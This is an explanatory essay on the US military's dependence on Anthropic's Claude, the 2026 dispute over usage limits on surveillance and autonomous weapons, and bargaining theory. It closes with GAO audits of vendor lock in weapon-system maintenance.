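# Military dependence on a single AI developer, and who gains bargaining power from it

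## Background: how the US military came to rely on one AI model

Between mid-2024 and early 2026, Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, was the only frontier model running on the US military's classified networks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Military staff used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic got into a dispute with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over two uses of Claude that the company would not allow. The department ordered Claude off its systems, declared Anthropic a security risk and spent much of 2026 moving to competitors' models.

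The Pentagon faced switching costs, the losses a buyer takes on when it changes supplier. These include money and time, retraining, new security approval and any drop in performance. Procurement specialists use the term vendor lock when a buyer stays with one supplier because it lacks the rights, data or means to use another. Anthropic risked losing a customer that could damage the rest of its business. How much bargaining power either side could gain from this depends first on what the military had bought.

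### From a user's request to the model

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a command and control platform made by the data analytics company Palantir, in many targeting operations. When an analyst asks Maven for a summary of several hundred intelligence reports, Palantir's software gathers the material needed and sends it with the request to a model. The analyst deals with Palantir rather than with Anthropic. Palantir is the integrator, the contractor that builds a model into a military system. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

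The package next reaches a cloud, meaning servers that another company runs. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon jointly announced that Claude would work inside Palantir's AI Platform on Amazon Web Services, in a statement that appears in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). TechPowerUp reported that SageMaker, an Amazon service for running models, provided the connection, and that Palantir held the security accreditation for the environment around it.

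The last part of the system is the model itself, a very large file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Palantir's software returns the model's answer to the analyst, who decides what to do with it.

The military controls who may log in and what happens after the model answers. Palantir controls the software in between, and Amazon controls the machines. Anthropic, the developer, decides what goes into the model before delivery. After delivery, it cannot view the military's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evidence came from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not contest, though it had strong reason to.

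The Pentagon is therefore mostly paying for access. Data rights, the government's licence to use and share technical data and software that a contractor made, matter a good deal in weapons buying, but with AI the military is largely renting, as Toh and Mullins put it. A deployed model also doesn't change after delivery, so to improve it the developer has to train and supply a new one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted new models fast, and the January 2026 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying. Under that policy, the military needs the developer again at every release, even if the developer cannot alter the copy already in use.

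A developer can limit the use of its model in several ways. Anthropic trains Claude to behave in certain ways, and it runs the commercial version with classifiers, filters and monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In place of these safeguards, Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. This left Anthropic relying on its usage policy, which included the two limits at the centre of the dispute. The district court found that, for Pentagon work, the policy was purely contractual and there was no technical means of enforcing it.

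### Security approval and the road to a single supplier

The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet and reserves them for secret information. Before software can run on one, an official must review the system and accept its risks in writing, a decision known as an authority to operate. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by Impact Level. Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, as OODA Loop explains. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies accredited at that level in 2024. The supplier needs vetting too, and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to grant Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance.

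All this takes time however good a model is, so a rival as capable as Claude could not have replaced it on a secret network immediately. Hegseth's memorandum lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the Department of War should remove.

Anthropic gained access to classified networks early, largely through companies that already had it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its work on those networks to June 2024. The partnership with Palantir and Amazon followed that November, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner platforms. Anthropic publicly launched Claude Gov in June 2025 with *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), restricting access to people working in classified environments.

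On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could spend up to $200 million on each contract, according to CDAO (2025). Despite the equal limits, Anthropic was ahead in classified work. As late as February 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, but their models were not yet used for classified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

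The reasons no second supplier appeared sooner are less well documented. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports one explanation that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave on a podcast in March 2026. He said Claude had become "deeply embedded", while other AI companies had been less aggressive about placing their own engineers with customers. By September he was also blaming his own side. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him telling journalists that relying on one model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute, since any single developer might fall behind. Michael was Anthropic's main opponent in the negotiations, which may have colored his accounts. His September admission is probably more reliable, because an official gains little by saying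 that his department had left itself without an alternative.

### How the dispute unfolded

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began examining Anthropic's contracts, whose terms he thought were too restrictive. He asked the company about a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm, and by his account in SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered an exception each time. Michael decided that exceptions were not enough, because he could not foresee twenty years of military uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outraged Michael with his answer to the missile scenario in early December, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later declared in court that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic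 had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon and Anthropic had begun to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon required an "any lawful use" clause (some texts say "all lawful purposes"), which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

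That same month US forces used Claude in a raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic calls the inquiry routine. Michael took it as a warning that the software might refuse or fail in the next operation, and he described the leadership's reaction as a "whoa moment", Ma reported. Amodei denied having raised any concern about the raid. The court record shows that he told the Pentagon, before any penalty was imposed, that the company had no objection to the use, but it does not show what the executive had in mind.

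From there the main dates run as follows.

- February 24, 2026: Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday evening, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to take on defense work, as Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* explains.
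- February 26: Amodei refused in public.
- February 27: President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks soon afterwards, Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* adds.
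- March 3 to 5: the designation became formal. Sources differ on the day because there were several steps. Hegseth's determination bears the date March 3, and Anthropic received its letter on March 4, as Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, confirmed. Scientific American put the notice to the company on Thursday, March 5, and that evening Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported the notice to Congress.
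- August 27: a federal district court in California, where Anthropic had sued in March, ruled for the company on most of its claims.
- September: a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and challenges to the second go straight to the appeals court in Washington.
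- October 5: the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, as 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed in Korea.

The Pentagon first aimed to stop using Claude by the end of August. The military was still using it in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to BBC sources cited in 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Three weeks after the announcement, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement or had fully stopped using Claude. The October statement is therefore best read as the Pentagon's own account of its progress.

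### Two limits, and the objection to them

Anthropic set out its position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The first limit was on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei supported foreign intelligence work but argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could automatically assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population.

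The second limit was on fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei objected to them because he did not think current models were reliable enough, and he said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve the models. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. He accepted that the military could choose its suppliers, promised to help with a handover, and said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither limit had slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

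Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in doing either thing, Breaking Defense reported, but the Pentagon rejected a company's right to prohibit them by contract. Michael made the fullest case for this position in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He argued that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar these uses, that the military has to prepare for what China may do, and that nobody can put the rules of the US military "in the hands of one private company". At some level, he said, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Officials also complained that the limits had too many gray areas to be workable. Michael offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, and invited Anthropic onto the Pentagon's AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new wording came with legal language that would let the military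 ignore the safeguards at will.

If both sides' accounts are accurate, the limits had hardly hindered the military by February 2026. They disagreed about cases that had not come up yet. On surveillance, there is a real gap between their positions. Buying commercial data on Americans is lawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would allow feeding that data to a model, while Anthropic's limit might not. On weapons, Michael cited the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. His best argument is that somebody has to decide unforeseen cases, possibly in minutes, and there are good reasons to want that to be an official who answers to elected leaders rather than a supplier.

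Both sides stood to lose if the negotiation failed. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios just before the February meeting. Michael told CBS News that no company would take out software the department was using until the department had an alternative. Anthropic could do without the contract, which was worth at most $200 million against annual revenue of about $14 billion, but losing the wider business that a designation put in danger would be harder. Insiders estimated that loss at tens of billions of dollars over the coming years, and thought rivals might need months to come close to Claude in military work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These estimates are guesses by unnamed people about each side's outside option, the best result it can get if the negotiation fails.

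Claude had no rival on the classified networks when the talks began, and within eight months of the ultimatum the Pentagon said Claude was no longer on them. Anthropic never signed the clause or gave up its limits, but they no longer bound the military, which had taken its work to other developers. The more general question is when a military's dependence on a developer lets that developer hold a limit on use.

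## What bargaining theory predicts

Economists worked out most of the relevant theory between the 1950s and the 1980s, using printing presses, car bodies and house sales as examples. They focused mostly on prices, but their reasoning also applies fairly well to limits on how a product is used. A supplier can insist on a limit, like a high price, only while the buyer would rather accept it than leave.

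### The hold-up problem

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a publisher who pays $5,500 a day for the use of a printing press. The owner spends $1,500 of that on running the press and $4,000 on paying for it, and so breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then cut the payment to just above $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to go elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up, where one party waits until the other has made an investment that is worth much less to anyone else, and then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later applied the term to this argument.

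The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper has to come out on time, so an owner who knows that no other press is available can allege breakdowns and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues point out that even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, because the publisher would lose heavily before a court could act. Book publishers have less to fear because they plan further ahead and can use presses anywhere in the country. This may be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't.

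The Pentagon and Anthropic were each exposed in this way. The military had built work around Claude, and Anthropic had invested in a security clearance and a special version of its model for a small group of customers. But the district court found that Anthropic could not shut down a model it had delivered. It could only threaten to withhold the next one, which would take longer to have an effect.

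Competition for the initial contract often doesn't prevent dependence on one supplier, as Williamson (1985) explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. Many suppliers may bid, but the winner and the buyer then invest in each other, and the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. Williamson calls this change the "fundamental transformation". The investment need not be in machinery. Staff learn one supplier's product, and the two organizations develop a shared vocabulary and some personal trust, all of which the buyer loses by leaving. The Pentagon's four equal contracts of July 2025 therefore did not put the suppliers on equal terms.

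A detailed contract can't remove the problem because its drafters can't foresee everything. Williamson also assumes that some people will exploit the gaps in a contract and that nobody can reliably identify those people beforehand. Emil Michael's complaint about Anthropic's exceptions is about such gaps. Each exception means another round of bargaining, possibly when delay would most harm the military. An "any lawful use" clause fills every gap in advance in the government's favor. The developer then bears the risk that the government will use the model in a way the developer would never have agreed to. Someone has to bear the risk of unforeseen cases, but the theory does not establish who should.

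One remedy that Klein and colleagues consider is a merger, such as the one between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body in 1926. In 1919, General Motors had agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher's investment in stamping machines but left General Motors open to overcharging, so the contract also fixed the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand then rose sharply, General Motors decided the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. A merger is not much of an option for the Pentagon. Williamson notes that governments are poorly placed to make things for themselves, which is why large defense work often stays under contract when a private company would have brought it in-house.

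The other main remedy is the prospect of future business. A supplier behaves well as long as continuing the relationship is worth more than exploiting the customer once. This restraint fails when both sides know the end date, because the supplier has no future business to protect at the end, and expecting bad behavior then can undermine cooperation earlier. The supplier's remaining reason to behave well is its reputation with other customers. This may have been one reason Anthropic promised to help with a handover, since other buyers would be watching how it treated a departing customer.

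### Switching costs and second suppliers

Hold-up theory concerns investments by either party, while the literature on switching costs concentrates on the buyer's. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) describe a "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern, in which suppliers charge low prices to win a customer and high prices once leaving would be expensive. Contracts encourage this because they often cover only the present, while the buyer is in effect choosing a supplier for years. The early bargain can compensate for the later high price, but Farrell and Klemperer doubt that it usually does so in full, and they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices on balance than to lower them.

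For limits on use, the equivalent would be a developer that starts out permissive and tightens its terms once the customer depends on it. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic instead gave up restrictions as the talks went on, and the Pentagon asked for new terms. Asking for new terms is not a breach, and some of the talks concerned a new platform, so the Pentagon's request was not hold-up in the strict sense of going back on an agreement. But a buyer worried about lock-in still has to consider what the supplier could do later.

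A supplier can sometimes profit by calming that worry. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) consider a monopolist whose customers must pay heavily to set up a new product. Customers may be reluctant to adopt it if they expect high prices afterwards. The monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor supply the same customers later, because this makes a low future price believable. The commitment raises profit when setup costs are large, but the monopolist can typically do as well without it when they are small.

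If a developer wants to keep limits on how its model is used, making the model easy to replace will lead a wary military to adopt it more readily but leave the developer with less to bargain with later. Buyers face a trade-off too. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* describes the "option value" that a buyer gets from being able to bring in a new supplier, and the resulting fall in the existing supplier's expected future profit. That expectation affects the supplier's early decisions. For example, a developer that expects to share the work may be less willing to spend 18 months on a clearance.

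### When an alternative improves the deal

In the standard model of bargaining, a better outside option often doesn't bring a better deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyzes two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum, where both lose from delay. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they divide 100 roughly evenly. Suppose one of them could leave and collect 30 elsewhere. A common approach gives that party the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65. In the turn-taking model, it still gets about 50, because nobody believes it would walk away from 50 to collect 30. The alternative matters only when it is worth more than 50. If it is worth 60, the other party has to offer 60.

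*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the two predictions with how people bargained, and the turn-taking model performed well against the conventional one. If this carries over to defense buying, the Pentagon gained little leverage over classified work from contracts with rivals whose models could not yet run on classified networks. A second supplier improves the buyer's terms only when switching to it would be better than accepting the current offer, and the improvement can then be sudden.

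*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two reasons why parties settle: dislike of delay and fear that the talks will collapse. The more patient party gets a better share. In a version where each side loses a fixed amount for every round of delay, the side that loses less takes nearly everything. What each party receives during a dispute therefore matters, as well as what it would get afterwards. Claude kept running on the classified networks during the talks, so delay did the Pentagon fairly little harm, at least until it wanted a newer model. Hegseth's Friday deadline made delay damaging for Anthropic.

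These results depend on details that are hard to observe in a real negotiation. In the basic model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, there are several possible outcomes, and the threat "this is my final offer" is credible in only some of them.

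### Making a refusal believable

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to make such a threat credible. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained power by giving up the freedom to concede. Schelling notes a weakness in the plan, which is that the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer.

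Enforceable bets are rare, so negotiators more often stake their reputation, which requires an audience that can see both the demand and the result. A party with many similar negotiations ahead can say that giving way in this one would force it to give way in all of them. A firm commitment usually also rests on a principle, because without one there is no obvious reason to stop at one figure rather than the next. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks to show the employer that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less than they demanded.

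Anthropic and the Pentagon both had ways to commit themselves to a position. Amodei refused in public and gave reasons of principle for two named limits, which made it harder to back down later. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so every other developer would have seen a concession to Anthropic. His order was a weaker commitment than a law, because he could change it himself. If both sides commit themselves, they may lose a deal that both would have preferred to none. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may have sent a binding offer before the other's arrives, so that neither can retreat.

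To get out of such a deadlock, a side needs an excuse to back down, preferably a reading of its original commitment that allows the concession. Michael's offer to acknowledge existing laws and policies in writing might have served as one. Anthropic would have had a written statement to point to, and the Pentagon would have accepted no new restriction. But because the offer added no restriction, it was a poor substitute for a limit if Anthropic wanted protection against changes in those laws and policies.

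Schelling also discusses promises, which are harder to rely on when nobody can observe whether the other party keeps them. A customer that accepts a limit on use is making a promise, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. A customer that disliked the limits but expected no one to check could have signed anyway. The Pentagon instead fought over the wording, which suggests that it expected to have to keep the promise or objected to making one at all.

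### An illustration with numbers

A small model brings these ideas together. The figures are invented for illustration and do not estimate anything about Claude. Let V be what the incumbent developer's model is worth to the buyer without limits, after paying for it, and let L be what a limit costs the buyer. A rival's model, without the limit, is worth R, and moving to it costs S. The buyer gets V − L by staying and R − S by leaving, so it accepts the limit if

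V − L ≥ R − S.

Rearranging this gives the costliest limit the developer can hold:

L ≤ (V − R) + S.

The ceiling is thus the incumbent's lead in quality plus the switching cost.

| | Weak rival, hard to switch | Strong rival, easy to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent without limits (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the limit (L) | 10 | 10 |
| Rival (R) | 80 | 97 |
| Switching cost (S) | 30 | 5 |
| Buyer's result if it stays | 90 | 90 |
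| Buyer's result if it leaves | 50 | 92 |
| Costliest limit the buyer accepts | 50 | 8 |
| Outcome | Limit holds | Limit fails |

The two columns differ only in the alternative; the limit and the incumbent's model are the same. A higher price reduces how burdensome a limit the incumbent can hold. If the incumbent with the weak rival raised its price by 20, V would fall to 80 and the most burdensome limit it could hold would fall from 50 to 30. A developer that cares about limits therefore has a reason to charge less than it could.

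Whether the developer wants to hold the limit is a separate question from how much bargaining power it has. It may lose staff, customers or reputation if it concedes, or it may expect the use itself to do harm. Suppose it values these losses and harms at 15 and the profit from the contract at 5. The developer refuses, since it would rather lose 5 than 15. If the buyer can turn to the strong rival, it then leaves, and neither side has made a mistake.

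If the buyer can impose a penalty of 20 on a developer that refuses, the developer loses 25 by refusing and 15 by conceding, so it concedes. It would do so even if the rival were weak and the buyer would have accepted the limit when faced with a firm refusal. Unlike most customers, government buyers have penalties of this kind, and the actual ones need separate examination. In the model, a penalty works only if the developer finds it credible. Suppose the developer expects to fight the penalty in court and, for simplicity, that it loses either the full 20 or nothing. It concedes only if it thinks the penalty has a better than even chance of standing, because only then does the expected loss, plus the lost profit of 5, exceed 15. A developer that refuses despite a threatened penalty may place a high value on its limits, or it may just expect to win in court.

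Concern about precedent can lead the buyer to leave even when staying would give it a better result on this contract. With the weak rival, leaving reduces the buyer's result from 90 to 50, so it leaves only if deterring similar demands from other suppliers is worth more than 40 to it. That is a lot to give up if the buyer has one other supplier, but perhaps reasonable if it expects to buy AI from many companies for decades. The developer also has to consider precedent, since giving way to one government could bring the same demand from others.

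### How leverage shrinks during a migration

The switching cost, S, is highest before the buyer starts moving to a rival. The buyer can't recover what it spends on training staff, rebuilding connections and getting the rival approved, so only the remaining cost affects its next decision. In the weak-rival example, once the buyer has spent 15 of the 30, the ceiling has fallen from 50 to 35. When the rival is fully installed alongside the incumbent, S is zero and the ceiling is 20, the incumbent's lead in quality. The limit, which costs 10, would still hold. But if the rival's model has improved from 80 to 95 in the meantime, the ceiling falls to 5 and the limit fails.

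Once the buyer has replaced the incumbent, the switching cost protects the rival's terms instead. Suppose that returning would also cost 30. With the rival still at 80, the buyer compares 80 for staying with 70 for returning to the old model without any limits. The ceiling is now minus 10, so the former incumbent could not hold even a limit that cost the buyer nothing, and would have to offer a discount of at least 10 to be considered.

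Timing therefore matters to both sides. A developer gets the best terms before any rival is approved to run on the same network. A buyer does best to start migrating before it opens the dispute, or at least to keep the old model running during the move, so that it is never without a working model. President Trump's six-month phase-out period had this effect. So did Anthropic's offer to help with the handover, since a supplier that helps the buyer replace it reduces the switching cost on which its leverage depends.

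### What the model leaves out

The model treats its quantities as known, but in the dispute over Claude the two sides seem to have disagreed most about L. Amodei's account suggests the limits have caused almost no loss so far, while Michael worried about rare emergencies. If a limit has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 1,000, its expected loss is 10, as in the table. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 will expect a loss of 100, twice the ceiling even where the rival is weak. Two honest negotiators could therefore disagree about whether the buyer should accept the same clause.

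The buying side also includes several parties with different interests. The analysts who use a model lose most from a bad replacement, the integrator has to rewrite its software, and the official who runs the negotiation may gain from looking firm. Schelling discusses agents whose incentives differ from those of the people they represent, and such an agent might leave the developer when the military as a whole would do better to stay. A developer has investors who may want the contract and employees who may resign over it. Staff pressure makes conceding more damaging to the developer and, if the military can see it, makes a refusal more believable, much as restless union members strengthen their leaders' position.

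Objections of principle are the hardest thing to fit into bargaining theory. A developer that regards a use as simply wrong will not agree to it under any penalty, though a large penalty may leave the company too weak for its refusal to matter. The Pentagon's objection was partly of this kind. If officials object to any private company setting limits on the armed forces, how strongly they object does not depend on how often a limit would get in the way of an operation, and a developer cannot make the limit acceptable by drafting it more narrowly.

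## Government audits of vendor lock in weapon systems

The US military relied on single suppliers long before it bought any AI. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), by Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes in detail how this reliance develops. Between March 2024 and September 2025, GAO staff examined five weapons already in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armored vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. They asked how each program had planned for the technical data it would need, what data it had received, and what happened when data or rights were missing.

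GAO read planning and contract documents and interviewed program officials, maintenance staff and the Pentagon's intellectual property specialists. It picked weapons with data rights problems described in earlier reports, so the sample can't show how common such problems are. GAO doesn't mention interviewing contractors in its description of its method. The cases are detailed, but they mostly reflect how the buyer's staff see them.

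### What the military may do with a contractor's data

A company that develops a weapon generally owns its drawings, manuals and software, and the government receives a licence to use them. Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, the breadth of that licence depends mainly on who paid for development.

| Who paid | Usual licence | What the government may do with the technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Use it for any purpose and give it to anyone |
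| Government and company | Government purpose rights | Use it freely and share it with other companies for government work, but not for commercial sale |
| Company alone | Limited rights | Use it inside the government, but not manufacture from it or give it to a competitor, with narrow exceptions such as emergency repairs |

The two sides can also negotiate a licence of their own, though the Pentagon may not accept less than limited rights.

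The government gets unlimited rights to some types of data regardless of who paid. One type is "form, fit and function" data, which describes an item's dimensions, connections and performance in enough detail to identify an interchangeable part. Another is data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training. The law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data" from this second type, meaning the steps and sequences a manufacturer uses to produce an item.

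Many disputes come from that exception, because a repair can involve remaking a part. A maintainer replacing a corroded panel, for example, needs both the instructions for removing the old panel, which are maintenance data, and the method for shaping and coating a new one, which may be manufacturing data. The Pentagon's specialists told GAO that such overlaps are not uncommon. GAO suggested that Congress clarify how to treat data that fits both descriptions.

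A licence is also of little use without the data. The Pentagon buys technical data packages at three levels of detail. The lowest may contain little more than sketches, while the highest lets a competent manufacturer reproduce the item without the original designer's help. A program can therefore have broad rights to a package that lacks the detail needed for repairs.

### Cables, corrosion and a crane

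Vendor lock had affected maintenance in all five programs. F/A-18 maintainers have tried for more than a decade to buy the data rights for certain radio frequency cables that only one vendor can make. They decided that reverse engineering the cables or paying for a stockpile would cost too much, so they take cables from grounded aircraft. Similarly, when spare parts for a submarine arrive late, maintainers take them from another submarine.

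The F-35 has significant corrosion that military maintainers cannot repair without contractor support because they lack the technical data. Maintainers say there are too few contractors to keep up. When a hydraulic motor in a crane broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, the repair company the Navy hired would not replace it unless the motor's manufacturer was present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. Manufacturers take repair jobs in the order they come in, so the Navy can't have an urgent ship repaired first.

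The Army tried repeatedly to get unlimited rights for the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract, worth about $534 million, without competition. GAO does not estimate what a competitive contract would have cost, so it is hard to say how much of that sum is due to vendor lock.

Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) describes written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren in which General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer, compared contractors' work with what Marines could do themselves. A control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs $3,040.88 to replace, and the repair takes about eight months through a contractor. A trained Marine could do the work in about four hours, and the whole cycle could take less than a month with access to an original part. Marines also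 designed a replacement antenna mast that they can build in 10 hours for $10. The manufacturer's version costs up to $5,644.37 and can take more than seven months to arrive. The $10 presumably excludes labor, and Gering was answering a senator who had sponsored legislation on repairs, but the waiting times would be striking even if the prices were closer.

The Pentagon surveyed more than 200 programs about these problems, and the results were published in 2022. According to GAO's summary, half of the programs that responded said gaps in data or rights had hindered competitive buying or the military's own maintenance. They attributed most of their justifications for buying without competition to inadequate data, software or licences, and most had been unable to remove the barriers. Nearly half said the price quoted for the missing material was not fair and reasonable.

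That last figure may be unreliable. GAO had found in 2021 that the Pentagon lacked expertise in valuing intellectual property, so its program offices may have judged fair prices poorly. Officials who have to justify a contract without competition may also cite missing data because it is convenient. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that GAO's five programs are isolated cases.

### Rights the Pentagon loses track of

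Some of the dependence comes from the Pentagon's record-keeping. Contractors mark their documents to show which restrictions apply, and the government has unlimited rights to any document without a marking. Companies therefore have a reason to claim restrictions broadly, and program offices have to check the markings.

In the F/A-18 program, two people sample 5 percent of the documents in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. Officials reported rejecting 80 percent of deliveries over improper markings. A small share of mismarked documents could produce that rate. If 3 percent of the documents in a delivery of 1,000 were mismarked, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them nearly 80 percent of the time. The rejection rate shows that faulty deliveries are routine, but not whether the contractor was overreaching or careless.

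Other programs check their deliverables less thoroughly. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 separate deliverables, and officials were unsure whether the office had reviewed everything it received. A program that fails to record which rights it bought may pay for them again years later. The Air Force built a tool to search old contracts, and a search showed that the government already had full rights to a troublesome F-15 part. By February 2025, only the team that made the tool could still use it, because no single program wanted to fund something that served them all.

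The F-35 program also took until July 2025 to release an intellectual property strategy, which GAO had recommended in 2014.

### When the Pentagon can bargain

The Pentagon's intellectual property specialists told GAO that a program's leverage to obtain data and rights is greatest early in an acquisition. This fits Williamson's "fundamental transformation", since companies may offer data rights to win a contract while they still have competitors. Officials across the department agreed that once production has ended, few options remain, and these generally work less well than contracting for the rights at the start.

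The office has the most bargaining power during early planning, when it knows least about its needs and has to guess which parts will fail decades later and who will repair them. For many years the Pentagon also chose to leave the problem to its suppliers. Acquisition rules encouraged programs to use long-term contractor support as much as possible, according to *Who Controls the Wrench*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An office that expected the manufacturer to do the repairs had little reason to pay for the drawings.

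Suppliers can take vendor lock into account when they bid. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for repair rights, says operation and maintenance make up as much as 70 percent of a program's total cost. It also says GAO has reported that contractors sometimes deliberately bid low to win that later business. This fits Farrell and Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern well.

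The government can regain leverage, though, whenever the supplier wants a new order. All five programs had obtained some technical data after the early stages or planned to do so. When the Army added a larger gun to the Stryker, it scored bidders higher if they offered more data rights. The winner, which does not make the basic Stryker, provided a complete data package for the gun system and its integration with the vehicle. The competition did not secure the same rights for the basic vehicles the Army already owned, which stayed under the $534 million contract.

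The Navy's F/A-18 program bought a full technical data package along with its last batch of aircraft, probably the last time it could offer the manufacturer a large order. The two sides negotiated a licence with three tiers. The government may share data in the first tier with anyone. The second tier gives the manufacturer the first chance at the work it most wants to keep, on new parts and safety-critical items, but the government can take the data to another company if the manufacturer declines. The third tier consists of 20 specifications that a few officials may see on request. The manufacturer has been removing sensitive material from these so that they can move to the second tier.

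Programs without such an opening have found partial remedies. The submarine program planned to stockpile parts that take a long time to make. Littoral Combat Ship maintainers began contracting directly with component makers, which officials said had reduced delays.

### The contractors' case

Contractors object that the government often wants something it did not pay for. If a company develops a component with its own money, the manufacturing method may be its main advantage over competitors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a technology policy think tank, opposed a proposal to require that all future defense contracts supply whatever the military needs for repairs. Quoting an industry association, it warned that the requirement could cover manufacturing data developed at private expense. The Pentagon could then have passed that data to any authorized contractor,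 including a direct competitor.

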